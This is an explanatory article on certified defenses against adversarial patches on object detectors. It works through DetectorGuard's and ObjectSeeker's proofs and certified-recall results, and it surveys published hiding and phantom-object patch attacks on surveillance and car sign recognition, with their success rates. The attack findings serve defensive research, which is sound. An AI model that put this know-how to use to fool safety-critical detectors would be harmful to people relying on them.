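# Hiding attacks and phantom-object attacks: what certified patch defenses for object detectors guarantee

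## What can a patch do to an object detector, and what does a certificate promise?

An object detector is a program that finds the objects in an image, draws a rectangle around each one and labels it with a category, such as person, car or stop sign. Surveillance cameras and driver-assistance systems depend on object detectors. An adversarial patch is a bounded region of the image whose pixels an attacker can set to any values. In practice, it is usually a printed sticker, poster or piece of clothing. A hiding attack uses a patch to make the detector miss a real object, and a phantom-object attack uses one to make it report an object that is not there. Papers also call phantom-object attacks "appearing", "creating" or "FP" (false-positive) attacks.

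Some defenses come with a certificate, which is a proof that a stated property of the output holds for every patch within stated limits, whatever method the attacker uses. *DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) gave the first such proof for hiding attacks on object detectors, and *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) gave one that covers many more objects. Neither proof rules out phantom objects. How much that matters depends on the detector's job, because a system that watches a fence can tolerate a different mix of missed and phantom objects than a system that picks targets.

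### Boxes, overlap and error counts

A detector takes an image and returns a set of boxes. Each box has four coordinates, a class label and a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the detector discards boxes that score below a chosen threshold. Researchers grade the output by comparing it with "ground-truth" boxes that mark where the real objects are. A detected box counts as correct if it has the same label as a ground-truth box and overlaps it enough.

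The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Suppose the ground-truth box around a person is 100 pixels wide and 200 pixels high, and the detector draws a box of the same size 20 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 16,000 pixels and together cover 24,000, so the IoU is 0.67, and the detection passes the common threshold of 0.5.

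A correct box is a true positive (TP). Any other box is a false positive (FP), and a real object that no correct box marks is a false negative (FN). Precision is TP/(TP + FP), the share of reported boxes that are correct. Recall is TP/(TP + FN), the share of real objects that the detector found. Suppose a detector reports nine boxes in a scene with ten people, and eight of the boxes are correct. Precision is then 89% and recall is 80%. If patches hide three of the eight detected people, recall drops to 50% and precision to 83%. If a patch instead adds three people who do not exist, precision drops to 67% and recall stays at 80%. Recall alone therefore cannot measure the effect of a phantom-object attack. Many papers summarize the trade-off between precision and recall in one number, average precision (AP), which runs from 0 to 100 here; higher is better.

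The certified defenses use a more forgiving overlap measure, intersection over area (IoA), which divides the shared area by the area of the first box alone. When the first box is the real object's, IoA is the fraction of the object that the detected box covers, which is 0.8 in the shifted-box example. Xiang and Mittal argue that a patch may leave only a small part of the object recognizable, so a defense can hardly be expected to outline the object tightly. But IoA ignores how much else the detected box contains. A box around an entire 640 × 480 image has an IoA of 1 with the person in the example and an IoU of about 0.07.

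### What the attacker may change

Early research on fooling neural networks mostly studied faint changes spread over every pixel of an image, which are hard to bring about in the physical world. The patch threat model allows unlimited changes in a limited place. In the notation of Xiang and colleagues, an attacked image is

x′ = r ⊙ x + (1 − r) ⊙ x″

where x is the original image, r is a grid with a 1 at every pixel outside the patch and a 0 at every pixel inside it, ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, and x″ is any image whatever. So x′ equals x outside the patch and is arbitrary inside it. The set R lists the regions r that the attacker may use, and A(x) is the set of all the images x′ that those regions make possible.

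R defines the threat model by specifying the number of patches and their shape, size and location. For example, it might allow a single square with 2% of the image's pixels, at any position over the victim object. The formula doesn't restrict how the patch looks or how the attacker found it. It therefore also covers some physical effects, such as glare, fading ink and an odd viewing angle, which only change pixels inside the region. It doesn't cover a shadow that the patch casts on the wall behind it, because the shadow lies outside the region.

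DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker both sort patch locations into three classes. An over-patch lies on the victim object, a close-patch lies near it, and a far-patch lies away from it. The classes represent attackers with different access. A person can wear an over-patch, but someone who wants to hide another person's car may only be able to hang a poster across the street. Far-patches are a real concern, since Xiang and Mittal cite earlier experiments in which a physical patch hid objects it did not touch. A neural network can compute each part of its output from a wide area of the image, so a patch in one corner can affect the result elsewhere. Both papers exclude patches that cover the whole object, because then a human could not find the object either.

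### The two attacks, in early demonstrations and now

*Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019) showed that a patch on a piece of cardboard about 40 cm square could hide a person from YOLOv2, a popular detector at the time. When the team pasted the patch digitally onto the people in a standard set of pedestrian photographs, recall fell from 100% to 26%, while a patch of random noise lowered it only to 87%. (The 100% is true by construction, because the team used the detector's own output on the clean photographs as ground truth.) For the printed patch, they provided video footage but no success rate, and judged that it worked "quite well" if the person held it in the right position. The patch did not transfer well to detectors with a very different architecture. One variant also made the detector report the patch as an object of another class, in one case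 apparently a teddy bear. Missing the person is a false negative and reporting the other object is a false positive, so the same patch can carry out both attacks at once.

In *Seeing isn't Believing*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018) tested both attacks using stop signs. For the hiding attack, they put stickers over 20–25% of a real sign's face. For the phantom-object attack, they printed a 60 cm poster that the detector classified as a stop sign. They then drove past, filming through the windscreen with a phone from 25 metres away onwards. Depending on speed and road layout, the stickers fooled the detector in 60–75% of frames and the poster in 63–81%. Hiding worked better from afar, where less detail of the sign was visible, while the phantom sign worked better close up, where the camera could resolve the printed pattern.

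Those experiments used detectors released between 2015 and 2018. More recently, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, tested hiding patches on eleven detectors and found that the average AP for people dropped from 92.7 on clean images to 30.7. YOLOv7 kept an AP of 65, while Deformable DETR, which uses the newer transformer architecture, fell below 5. These are worst-case figures because the team optimized its patches on the detectors it attacked.

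There is less evidence on phantom-object attacks, with only one patch tested compared with dozens of hiding patches. The supplement to *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* recreates Zhao and colleagues' appearing attack with "person" as the false object and pastes the patch into scenes without people. Here a high AP means a successful attack, because the patch is counted as the person to be detected. AP reached 35 on YOLOv2, the detector the patch was optimized for, 11 on Faster R-CNN and under 2 on Mask R-CNN. The supplement notes that most work on defenses has not looked at appearing attacks.

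*DisPatch* (Ma, Aldeen and colleagues, 2025) tested both attacks physically. A printed 12-inch patch hid its wearer from YOLOv3 in 80–100% of video frames and from Faster R-CNN in 36–43%. The scoring favored the attacker, since a frame counted as a success unless the detector found the person with a confidence above 0.9. The phantom tests used 873 photographs of real patches in real scenes. Patches meant to produce any false object succeeded in 42% of cases, while patches meant to produce an object of a particular class succeeded in only 8%. This scoring was also lenient, requiring only a box with a confidence above 0.3 and a slight overlap with the patch. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports that printed patches 24 cm square hide people from pedestrian detectors across a range of distances and angles.

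Complete products can behave differently from the bare detectors inside them. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried published hiding attacks on the sign recognition of four commercial car models, without access to the software. Of 30 combinations of attack, sign and car, 28 had no effect and two worked every time. One likely reason is that the cars remember a detected sign until they have passed it. A hiding patch must therefore succeed at every moment when the system could detect the sign, whereas a phantom sign needs to succeed only once. Wang and colleagues prove that, under this design, hiding a sign is never easier than creating a phantom one. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) showed a phantom-sign attack working on commercial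 systems from leading car brands. Its rules disqualify any patch that people read as the real sign, which distinguishes phantoms from decoys, physical objects built to pass for a real target.

### Why a good test score was not enough

Most defenses against patches are empirical, meaning that their designers test them against known attacks and report how well the detector performs. Those results may not hold against an adaptive attacker, who knows the defense and designs the patch to get around it. In *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) found that simple attacks with full access to the system easily broke most of the defenses then available, which led them to propose the first certified defense against patches.

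The same pattern has appeared with detectors. When Zheng and colleagues adaptively attacked the empirical defenses in their benchmark, many of the defenses became much less effective. A filter that looks for a feature of known patches does little against a patch that lacks it. One defense, PAD, stayed fairly robust, which they attribute to the size and complexity of the model inside it, which make an adaptive patch hard to optimize. A better attack method could overcome that difficulty. PAD also takes about 30 seconds per image.

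More testing cannot close the gap because there are too many possible patches to try. In an image of 416 × 416 pixels, a square patch covering 1% of the area is about 42 pixels wide. It fits in roughly 140,000 positions, and the number of ways to color it has more than 12,000 digits. A certificate replaces testing with an argument about how the defense works. For instance, if a defense blanks out a part of the image that contains the whole patch, the patch's content cannot affect what the detector finds in the rest of the image.

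Jacob, Xiang and Mittal (2025), in *PatchDEMUX*, give a general definition. A certified defense consists of two procedures. The inference procedure, INFER, runs in the field and turns an image into an output. The certification procedure runs only during evaluation. It takes an image x, its true labels y and the allowed regions R, and computes a number τ such that

ρ(INFER(x′), y) ≥ τ for every x′ in A(x)

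where ρ is any chosen measure of quality, such as the number of correct detections. The bound τ holds against attacks that nobody has invented yet and against attackers who have read the source code.

A certificate does not hold outside its threat model. ObjectSeeker's threat model allows one patch per image, but Ma and colleagues put a patch on every person in their test photographs. Under one of their attacks on Faster R-CNN, the detector scored an AP of 18 with ObjectSeeker and 51 with no defense. This result does not contradict ObjectSeeker's proof, because the proof does not cover those photographs.

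Certificates are also limited because they require true labels. The certification procedure runs on a test set in which people have marked the objects, and it usually reports a certified recall, the share of those objects for which the proof succeeds. Images from a camera in the field have no such labels, so its operator can only assume that new scenes resemble the test set. *MRCert* (2026) criticizes one family of certified defenses, which use masking to flag attacked images, for offering no guarantee after deployment, and it tries to certify images that may already contain a patch.

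Certified defenses also tend to do worse than empirical ones against the attacks that researchers actually run. With a single patch per image and YOLOv3 as the detector, Zheng and colleagues measured an AP of 69 for both DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker, and 87 for NutNet, the best empirical defense in that comparison. *CertMask* (2025) lists heavier computation and more complex design as further drawbacks of certified defenses. A buyer who expects only off-the-shelf patches might reasonably prefer NutNet, since the case for a certificate depends on expecting an attacker who will study the system.

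### The two guarantees

Write F(x′) for the set of boxes that a defended detector outputs on the image x′, and G for the set of real objects in the scene. The property that would rule out hiding attacks and the property that would rule out phantoms look like this:

| | Detection guarantee, for one real object g | No-phantom guarantee, for one image x |
|---|---|---|
| In logic | For every x′ in A(x), there exists a box b in F(x′) with IoA(g, b) > T | For every x′ in A(x) and every box b in F(x′), there exists an object g in G that b matches |
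| In words | Whatever the patch, some box of the right class covers more than a fraction T of this object | Whatever the patch, each box in the output belongs to something real |

T is a number between 0 and 1 that the evaluator picks, and "matches" means having the same label and sufficient IoU. Both statements are certificates because they cover every x′. The detection guarantee requires at least one suitable box but doesn't restrict the rest of the output, so a patch could add many phantom pedestrians without violating it. The no-phantom guarantee sets a condition on every box, so an output with no boxes satisfies it.

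Neither guarantee implies the other. A detector that never outputs a box satisfies the no-phantom guarantee on every image but misses every object, while one that covers every image with boxes of every class and size satisfies the detection guarantee for every object but is useless. Adding boxes never breaks a detection guarantee, and deleting them never breaks a no-phantom guarantee, so a designer who works on only one guarantee has no formal reason to avoid weakening the other.

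The attacker may also change nothing, so the clean image x is itself in A(x). A detection guarantee therefore cannot hold for an object that the defended detector misses on the clean image, and a single false positive on the clean image violates the no-phantom guarantee as the table states it. A weaker and more practical version requires only that no patch add a false detection to those the detector already makes on the clean image.

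Some defenses can also output an alert, which reports an attack and withholds the boxes. DetectorGuard's certificate, for example, guarantees that under any allowed patch, the system either detects part of the object or raises an alert. An alert satisfies this modified detection guarantee without locating the object, and it also satisfies a guarantee against phantoms because it comes with no boxes. A system that raised an alert on every image would therefore meet both guarantees, so the proof is useful only if alerts are rare on clean images. For this reason, Xiang and Mittal count an object as certified only if their system also detects it correctly when no patch is present.

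## How does DetectorGuard prove that an object is detected or an alert is raised?

By 2021, researchers had certified several image classifiers against patches, but no object detectors. Xiang and Mittal wanted to reuse that work for detectors but faced two obstacles. First, a classifier gives a whole image one label, such as "dog", and a proof about one label doesn't cover a detector's list of boxes. Second, the certified classifiers were much less accurate than ordinary ones on images without a patch. The best of them lost more than 20% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test set with 1,000 categories. A detector built on such a classifier would make more mistakes per image because it has to judge many regions.

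DetectorGuard therefore uses a certified classifier only to check an ordinary detector. This base detector can be any off-the-shelf model, such as YOLOv4 or Faster R-CNN. It draws accurate boxes, but a patch can make it miss objects. An objectness predictor, built from the certified classifier, produces a coarse map of where there is probably an object of some kind. An objectness explainer then compares the boxes with the map. If the map shows an object where there is no box, DetectorGuard raises an alert. Otherwise it outputs the base detector's boxes unchanged.

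### Limiting what a patch can touch

A neural network for images first turns the picture into a grid of features. Each feature is a list of numbers computed from one region of the picture, called its receptive field. In ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, this region is 483 pixels wide, so even a small patch falls inside the receptive fields of most features. *PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) measured the effect on a ten-category test set. A patch covering 3% of the pixels raised the share of features that pointed to a wrong category from 15% to 56%, and the network misclassified 99% of the images.

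DetectorGuard's predictor uses BagNet, a variant of ResNet-50 with smaller filters, which shrink the receptive field to 33 × 33 pixels in the version used here. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) introduced BagNet to make a classifier's decisions easier to explain. This version still included the right category in its top five predictions for 87.6% of ImageNet images.

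Small receptive fields put a ceiling on the number of features that a patch can change. Along one side of the image, let p be the width of the patch, r the width of a receptive field and s the stride, the distance between the starts of neighboring fields. Field number i covers the pixels from is to is + r − 1. A patch on the pixels from a to a + p − 1 touches that field exactly when

a − r + 1 ≤ is ≤ a + p − 1

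This range contains p + r − 1 whole numbers, and at most (p + r − 1)/s of them, rounded up, are multiples of s. DetectorGuard's evaluation uses a patch of 32 × 32 pixels, a receptive field of 33 pixels and a stride of 8, so the patch can change at most 64/8 = 8 features in each direction. BagNet turns an image of 416 × 416 pixels into a grid of 48 × 48 features, so the patch can change at most 64 of 2,304 features, or less than 3%. With a receptive field of 483 pixels and the same stride, the limit would be 65 features in each direction. That is more than the width of the grid, so the bound would not rule out a patch that changes every feature.

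### Why scores stop at zero

Each feature gives every category a score, and the classifier combines the scores of all the features in a region. The attacker fully controls the features that the patch touches. If scores could be negative, a single feature could contribute minus a million for "dog" and cancel all the evidence from the rest of the animal.

DetectorGuard replaces every negative score with zero. To hide a dog, a patch can then at most reduce the "dog" scores of the features it touches to zero. It can't affect the scores of the other features, so their total is a lower bound on the evidence for the dog, however the attacker designs the patch. In a test by Xiang and colleagues on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, this clipping lowered the accuracy of the same version of BagNet only from 91.3% to 90.8%. DetectorGuard sets no upper limit on scores, because hiding an object requires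 lowering them.

### Turning scores into a map

The objectness predictor slides a window of 8 × 8 features across the grid and classifies the window at every position. It adds each window's scores to every cell inside that window, so a cell away from the edges collects scores from 64 windows. For each cell, it then keeps the highest total among the object categories and drops the label. A cell whose total exceeds a threshold becomes 1, or "lit", and every other cell becomes 0.

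These steps deal with two kinds of mistake the classifier makes on clean images. Because the map has no labels, it doesn't matter if the classifier confuses a bicycle with a motorbike. The threshold removes many of the places where the classifier mistakes background for an object with low confidence.

The network computes the features once per image, and all the windows reuse them. Building the map for a photograph from PASCAL VOC, a standard dataset with 20 categories, took 48.5 milliseconds, compared with 54.0 for YOLOv4. Map building and YOLOv4 can run in parallel on two graphics processors with almost no delay, but running both on one roughly doubles the total time.

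### Comparing the boxes with the map

The explainer erases every lit cell inside the base detector's boxes, since the boxes account for those cells. It then searches the remaining lit cells for clusters using DBSCAN, a standard clustering algorithm. With the settings that Xiang and Mittal chose, a cluster requires a cell with at least 24 lit cells within a distance of three. A circle of that radius on the grid contains only 29 cells, so a few scattered errors don't trigger an alert.

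The comparison can have three outcomes:

- **Match.** There is a box, and the map is lit inside it. DetectorGuard outputs the box, which is more precise than the map and comes with a label.
- **Malicious mismatch.** The map has a cluster of lit cells that no box accounts for. A hiding attack would leave this pattern, since the patch can defeat the base detector but has only a limited effect on the map. DetectorGuard raises an alert.
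- **Benign mismatch.** There is a box, but the map is dark inside it. DetectorGuard outputs the box anyway, because the certified classifier often misses real objects in clean images.

The third rule allows an accurate system to use a weak classifier. Xiang and Mittal could set the threshold high enough that the map rarely marks empty background as an object, even though it then misses many real objects. Those objects still appear in the output as long as the base detector finds them, but the same rule lets phantom boxes through.

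### The proof

Theorem 1 of the paper covers one real object in one clean image and a set of allowed patch locations. The certification procedure first checks that DetectorGuard detects the object in the clean image. Then, for each allowed location, it zeroes every score that a patch there could affect, rebuilds the map, and looks for a cluster within the object's box. If a cluster remains for every location, the theorem certifies the object.

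This is enough for a patch at any of those locations. Features that the patch doesn't touch are the same as in the clean image, and features that it does touch have scores of zero or more, so every total in the real map is at least as high as in the rebuilt one. Every cell that is lit in the rebuilt map is therefore also lit in the real map, and additional lit cells cannot break up a cluster, so the real map has a cluster on the object. If the base detector outputs a box that overlaps this cluster, it has detected part of the object. If it doesn't, the explainer leaves the cluster in place, even if there are boxes elsewhere in the image, and DetectorGuard raises an alert. The argument assumes nothing about how the base detector behaves under attack.

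The check also takes little compute. A patch of 32 × 32 pixels has about 148,000 possible positions in a 416 × 416 image, but because of the stride they correspond to fewer than 1,700 blocks of features. For each block, the procedure does arithmetic on the clean image's scores, without having to create a patch.

A smaller example with made-up numbers shows the calculation. Suppose the windows are 2 × 2 features and a patch can touch a block of 2 × 2 features. A dog covers 4 × 4 features, each with a "dog" score of 10, and the features around it score 0. A cell is lit if its total exceeds 75, and a cluster requires eight adjoining lit cells. The dog's top left cell lies in four windows, which have sums of 10, 20, 20 and 40, so its total is 90. A patch does the most damage in the middle of one edge of the dog. The table gives the totals when the patch covers the middle two features in each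 of the dog's top two rows.

| Row of the dog | Totals without a patch | Totals after zeroing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90, 120, 120, 90 | 60, 30, 30, 60 |
| 2 | 120, 160, 160, 120 | 90, 70, 70, 90 |
| 3 | 120, 160, 160, 120 | 110, 130, 130, 110 |
| 4 | 90, 120, 120, 90 | 90, 120, 120, 90 |

Without a patch, all 16 cells are lit. After zeroing, ten adjoining cells are still above 75, enough for a cluster. A patch in a corner or the center leaves 12 lit cells, and a patch partly off the dog leaves at least ten. The procedure therefore certifies this dog.

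A dog that covers only 3 × 3 features fails the same test. All nine of its cells are lit in the clean image, but a patch over one corner zeroes four of the nine scores and leaves only three cells lit. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that this dog is detected or an alert is raised, although an actual patch might still fail to hide it, for instance because the base detector finds it.

### What "detected" means, and why hiding came first

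The theorem's standard for detection is low. Any overlap between a box and the object is enough, which corresponds to T = 0 in the detection guarantee defined earlier. The explainer also ignores labels, so a patch that made the base detector report a person as a bench would not violate the theorem. ObjectSeeker, a paper by a team that includes both of DetectorGuard's designers, acknowledges that DetectorGuard does not guarantee the label.

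A box can count even if it ends a few pixels short of the object, because the explainer compares boxes on the feature grid, and the published formula for converting a box to grid coordinates includes every feature whose receptive field the box touches. For large objects, however, the mechanism is stricter than the theorem. A tiny box erases only the lit cells inside it, and the rest may still form a cluster and cause an alert.

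Xiang and Mittal defend the standard with the example of a self-driving car, which has enough information to make the right decision once it has detected part of a pedestrian. They use a similar example to explain why they worked on hiding attacks first. They divide detection into finding an object and then classifying it. A car that misses an oncoming vehicle may have a serious accident, but one that finds the vehicle and misclassifies it as a pedestrian can still stop. Where the label matters, as with traffic signs, a second classifier can examine the contents of the box, but a hiding attack that defeats the first step leaves no box to examine.

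Later stages of a system can correct or delete a box, but only if the detector produced one, so hiding is more basic than mislabeling. The argument doesn't establish that hiding is more harmful than a phantom object, because the example compares a missed car with a mislabeled car, and both cars are real. Stopping is the right response to a real obstacle whatever its label, but it may be dangerous on a fast road with nothing ahead. Xiang and Mittal treat phantoms as a kind of mislabeling, in which background is labeled as an object, and suggest an auxiliary classifier as an empirical remedy, which the theorem doesn't cover.

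### How many objects it certifies

Xiang and Mittal tested DetectorGuard on VOC, on COCO (a harder set with 80 categories) and on KITTI, a set of driving scenes where the classes were cars, pedestrians and cyclists. They scaled VOC and COCO images to 416 × 416 pixels and KITTI images to 224 × 740, and allowed one 32 × 32 pixel patch, about 0.6% of the image, at any location. Because checking every location takes time, they computed certified recall on 500 images from each set. The results with YOLOv4 as the base detector were as follows.

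| | VOC | COCO | KITTI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP on clean images, undefended | 92.9% | 73.6% | 93.1% |
| AP on clean images, with DetectorGuard | 92.4% | 73.4% | 92.4% |
| Clean images with a false alert | 4.0% | 1.6% | 1.7% |
| Certified recall, far-patch | 24.6% | 10.1% | 30.6% |
| Certified recall, close-patch | 18.6% | 6.5% | 10.9% |
| Certified recall, over-patch | 7.5% | 1.9% | 2.1% |

The last four rows depend on the base detector's confidence threshold, which Xiang and Mittal set so that the detector found 80% of the objects in clean VOC and KITTI images and 60% in clean COCO images. Here, an over-patch lies completely on the object, a close-patch is less than eight feature-grid cells from it, and a far-patch is farther away.

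Most objects get no certificate, even when the patch is far away, because of the objectness predictor. Its windows are eight cells wide, so no window can contain both a far-patch and part of the object. The zeroing step therefore changes nothing on the object, and the certificate fails only if DetectorGuard's map or its base detector had already missed the object in the clean image. Replacing YOLOv4 with a hypothetical base detector that makes no mistakes on clean images raises far-patch certified recall on VOC only to 28.6%. The map therefore has a cluster on fewer than three in ten objects even without an attack, and benign mismatches are the normal case. A lower threshold would produce clusters on more objects, but it would also cause more false alerts.

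Certified recall is lower against closer patches mainly because many objects are small. About 15% of the objects in VOC and 45% of those in COCO and KITTI are smaller than the patch, which can cover some of them completely. Even an object of 64 × 64 pixels affects only about 12 × 12 features, and a patch can zero 8 × 8 of them. In KITTI, 76% of objects are smaller than 64 × 64 pixels, which fits the steep fall in certified recall from 30.6% for far-patches to 2.1% for over-patches. Certified recall is higher for larger objects, such as dogs in VOC, for which it is around 60% against close-patches. Xiang and Mittal point out that a large object nearby usually matters more than a small one in the distance. This is a fair point for driving, but less so for a camera that watches a wide area.

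Shrinking the patch to 8 × 8 pixels raises certified recall on VOC with the perfect base detector by only 2.8 percentage points for over-patches and 2.0 for close-patches. One reason may be that the smaller patch has a sixteenth of the area but, by the ceiling formula, can still touch 5 × 5 features, compared with 8 × 8 for the larger patch.

Xiang and Mittal also tried two 32 × 32-pixel patches at once on 50 VOC images. This lowered the over-patch figure from 8.7% to 3.1% and left the far-patch figure at 27.3%. Because they checked only a sixteenth of the possible location pairs, the two-patch figures are estimates rather than certificates.

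Certified recall is a lower bound, so an object without a certificate may still be hard to hide. When Zheng and colleagues ran an actual attack, YOLOv3 had an AP of 69 with DetectorGuard and 32 without it. For Faster R-CNN, DetectorGuard raised AP from 44 to 71.

The paper describes this robustness as "free" because AP on clean images falls by less than one point. That drop already includes the effect of false alerts, because an image with an alert is scored as if the system had found nothing. But an operator would still notice the false alerts. If a camera analyzed one image per second and its images were like VOC photographs, a rate of 4.0% would mean 144 false alerts an hour. With the perfect base detector, the rate on VOC is only 0.9%, which suggests that most of YOLOv4's false alerts come from real objects that it missed and the map detected. These alerts are false only in the sense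 that there is no attack, but they still withhold every box in the image, including the correct ones.

Later base detectors did not change the results much. In the ObjectSeeker paper, Xiang and colleagues ran DetectorGuard with YOLOR, a newer model, against a patch covering 1% of the image, using somewhat different definitions of the location classes. On VOC, DetectorGuard certified 32.7% of objects against far-patches, 25.1% against close-patches and 12.0% against over-patches, and it raised false alerts on 5.2% of clean images. ObjectSeeker certified roughly twice as many objects in the same test, without using alerts.

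## How does ObjectSeeker prove detection without an alert?

DetectorGuard certifies few objects because its map comes from a certified classifier that misses most objects even without a patch. ObjectSeeker uses an ordinary detector instead. It runs the detector on many copies of the image, each with a different part blanked out, so that some copies contain none of the patch. The attacker can't influence what the detector finds in those copies, and the rest of the design ensures that these detections are kept in the output.

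### Blanking out a patch of unknown size

A defender who knew that the patch was a 32 × 32 pixel square could try a blank square of that size at every position, and one of them would cover the patch. Earlier masking defenses for classifiers rely on such knowledge. Jacob and colleagues explain that PatchCleanser, for example, needs an upper estimate of the patch size to generate its masks. If the real patch is larger than the estimate, there may be no mask that covers it.

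Xiang and colleagues avoid the estimate by dividing the image with k vertical and k horizontal lines, evenly spaced in each direction. Each line splits the image into two parts, which they call halves even though most of the splits are uneven. ObjectSeeker blanks one part and runs the detector on the other, then does the reverse. With 2k lines and two parts per line, this makes 4k masked images. The default is k = 30, so the detector runs on 120 masked images and the original.

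If a line doesn't cross the patch, the whole patch lies on one side of it, and the copy with that side blanked contains none of the patch. The same settings work for patches of different sizes, shapes and positions. A rectangular patch would have to span nearly the full width and height of the image to cross all 60 lines. But a thin diagonal strip from corner to corner would also cross them all, and no mask would remove all of it.

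Suppose an image is 620 × 620 pixels, so that the lines are 20 pixels apart. A square patch covering 1% of the image is 62 pixels wide. Suppose it covers columns 215 to 276, and the object it is meant to hide is 100 × 100 pixels and covers columns 240 to 339. The first line to the right of the patch is at column 280. When ObjectSeeker blanks everything to the left of that line, it removes the patch and leaves 60% of the object visible, which may be enough for the detector to recognize it. Another object in the same scene may need a different mask, since each object only has to be detected in one patch-free copy.

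### Removing duplicates safely

The detector usually finds the same object in many of the masked images. In an illustration by Xiang and colleagues, it finds a motorbike once in the original image and eight more times in masked copies. They call a detection in the original image a base box and one in a masked copy a masked box. If ObjectSeeker reported all nine boxes, eight would count as false positives, so it prunes them in two steps.

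ObjectSeeker first filters the masked boxes, deleting any box if a base box with the same label covers more than a fraction τ of it (0.6 by default). The covered fraction is the IoA with the masked box as the first box. A box around the front half of the motorbike lies entirely inside the box around the whole motorbike, so its IoA is 1, while the IoU of the two boxes is about 0.5. Filtering by IoA therefore removes partial views as duplicates, which filtering by IoU would often miss.

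The second step merges the masked boxes that remain. The clustering algorithm DBSCAN links two boxes with the same label if one covers at least about 90% of the other, and ObjectSeeker replaces each cluster with the union of its boxes. It then outputs the base boxes and these merged boxes. In the motorbike example without a patch, the base box filters out all eight masked boxes, so only the base box remains. With a patch, the base box is gone, and ObjectSeeker merges three masked boxes into one.

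The patch remains in the original image and in many of the masked copies, and the attacker may control every box the detector reports there. If pruning deleted any box that a more confident one touched, an attacker who knew this rule could plant a confident box next to the object, slightly overlapping the good masked box, and the good box would be deleted.

ObjectSeeker's rules prevent this because a base box can delete a masked box only by covering more than 60% of it, and that base box then appears in the output. If the masked box lies mostly on the object, that base box must also cover part of the object. In the merging step, the merged box contains every box in its cluster, so planted boxes can at worst make it too large.

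### The bound

The proof expresses this argument numerically. Let b_gt be the true box of the object, b_m a masked box from a copy without the patch, and b_b a base box that deletes b_m. We write |b| for the area of a box b in pixels.

Because b_b deletes b_m, the two boxes share more than τ|b_m| pixels. Some of those pixels may lie outside the object, but no more than the part of b_m that is outside the object, written |b_m \ b_gt|. So b_b covers more than τ|b_m| − |b_m \ b_gt| pixels of the object. Dividing by the object's area gives

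IoA(b_gt, b_b) > (τ|b_m| − |b_m \ b_gt|) / |b_gt|

In the example above, the object has 10,000 pixels. Suppose the mask leaves the object's right-hand 60 columns visible, and the detector draws a box around them that is ten columns too wide. This masked box has 7,000 pixels, 1,000 of them outside the object. With τ = 0.6, the bound is (0.6 × 7,000 − 1,000)/10,000 = 0.32, so any base box that deletes this masked box covers more than 32% of the object.

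The attacker can get close to this limit. A base box planted over the right-hand 43 columns of the masked box covers 61% of the masked box, which is enough to delete it, but only 33 of the object's 100 columns. If no base box deletes the masked box, the output contains a box that covers at least 60% of the object. ObjectSeeker can guarantee only the worse of these two results.

A slightly different form of the bound shows what it depends on:

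(τ|b_m ∩ b_gt| − (1 − τ)|b_m \ b_gt|) / |b_gt|

The first term counts the pixels of the masked box that are on the object, and the second subtracts a penalty for those that are not. The result cannot exceed τ, even if the masked box fits the object perfectly, so with the default setting ObjectSeeker cannot certify that a box will cover more than 60% of an object.

The certification procedure checks every patch location that the threat model allows. For each location, it searches the masks that cover the whole patch for a masked box whose bound exceeds the threshold T. If it finds one for every location, the object is certified. The procedure can use the clean test image because a mask that covers the whole patch leaves the same pixels whether or not the patch is there. It needs only 120 detector runs per image, regardless of the number of locations. Unlike the deployed defense, it requires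 the patch's size and shape as inputs, because no defense can be certified against an unrestricted patch.

### How many objects it certifies

Xiang and colleagues tested ObjectSeeker with YOLOR and with a Mask R-CNN detector built on a Swin Transformer, called Swin below. They allowed one square patch covering 1% of the image's pixels and set T = 0. They chose confidence thresholds that gave the same recall on clean images as in the DetectorGuard tests.

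But they defined the locations differently. An over-patch has at least one pixel inside the object's box, a far-patch is separated from the object by more than 10% of the image's height and width, and all other patches are close-patches. The table gives ObjectSeeker's certified recall, with DetectorGuard's result from the same paper in parentheses.

| Dataset and base detector | Far-patch | Close-patch | Over-patch |
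|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, Swin | 68.0% (31.2%) | 55.2% (23.0%) | 22.5% (10.4%) |
| VOC, YOLOR | 58.9% (32.7%) | 46.7% (25.1%) | 18.0% (12.0%) |
| COCO, Swin | 34.9% (11.4%) | 24.8% (6.8%) | 11.7% (2.4%) |
| COCO, YOLOR | 41.5% (13.7%) | 28.8% (8.0%) | 15.5% (3.0%) |
| KITTI, YOLOR | 82.3% (24.2%) | 48.9% (8.3%) | 10.3% (0.7%) |

For 68.0% of the objects in VOC, no far-patch of this size can hide the object from the Swin version of ObjectSeeker. If the attacker can put the patch anywhere, the over-patch figure applies, because Xiang and colleagues found that certified recall against all locations together was identical to certified recall against over-patches. By that measure, ObjectSeeker cannot certify more than three-quarters of the objects in every dataset.

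The defense reduces accuracy only slightly on clean images. On VOC, AP fell from 93.9 to 92.6 with Swin and from 94.3 to 92.9 with YOLOR, and on COCO it fell by one point or less.

Far-patches do the least harm because the lines are only about 3% of the image's width or height apart, so at least one line always fits into the gap between a far-patch and the object. Some mask therefore removes the patch and leaves the object whole. Certification can still fail if the detector misses the object when much of the background is masked, or detects it with too little confidence. ObjectSeeker applies a stricter confidence threshold to masked boxes than to base boxes, at least 0.8 for both detectors on VOC. Lowering the threshold would certify more objects but let more mistaken boxes into the output.

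With YOLOR on VOC, increasing the patch from 1% to 10% of the image barely changed certified recall when the patch stayed off the object (far-patches and close-patches), but steadily lowered it for over-patches. The patch's shape also mattered little. For rectangles ranging from 16 times as wide as they were tall to 16 times as tall as they were wide, certified recall against over-patches ranged from 16.8% to 21.3%. A certificate for a rectangle also holds for any shape that fits inside it, such as a circle.

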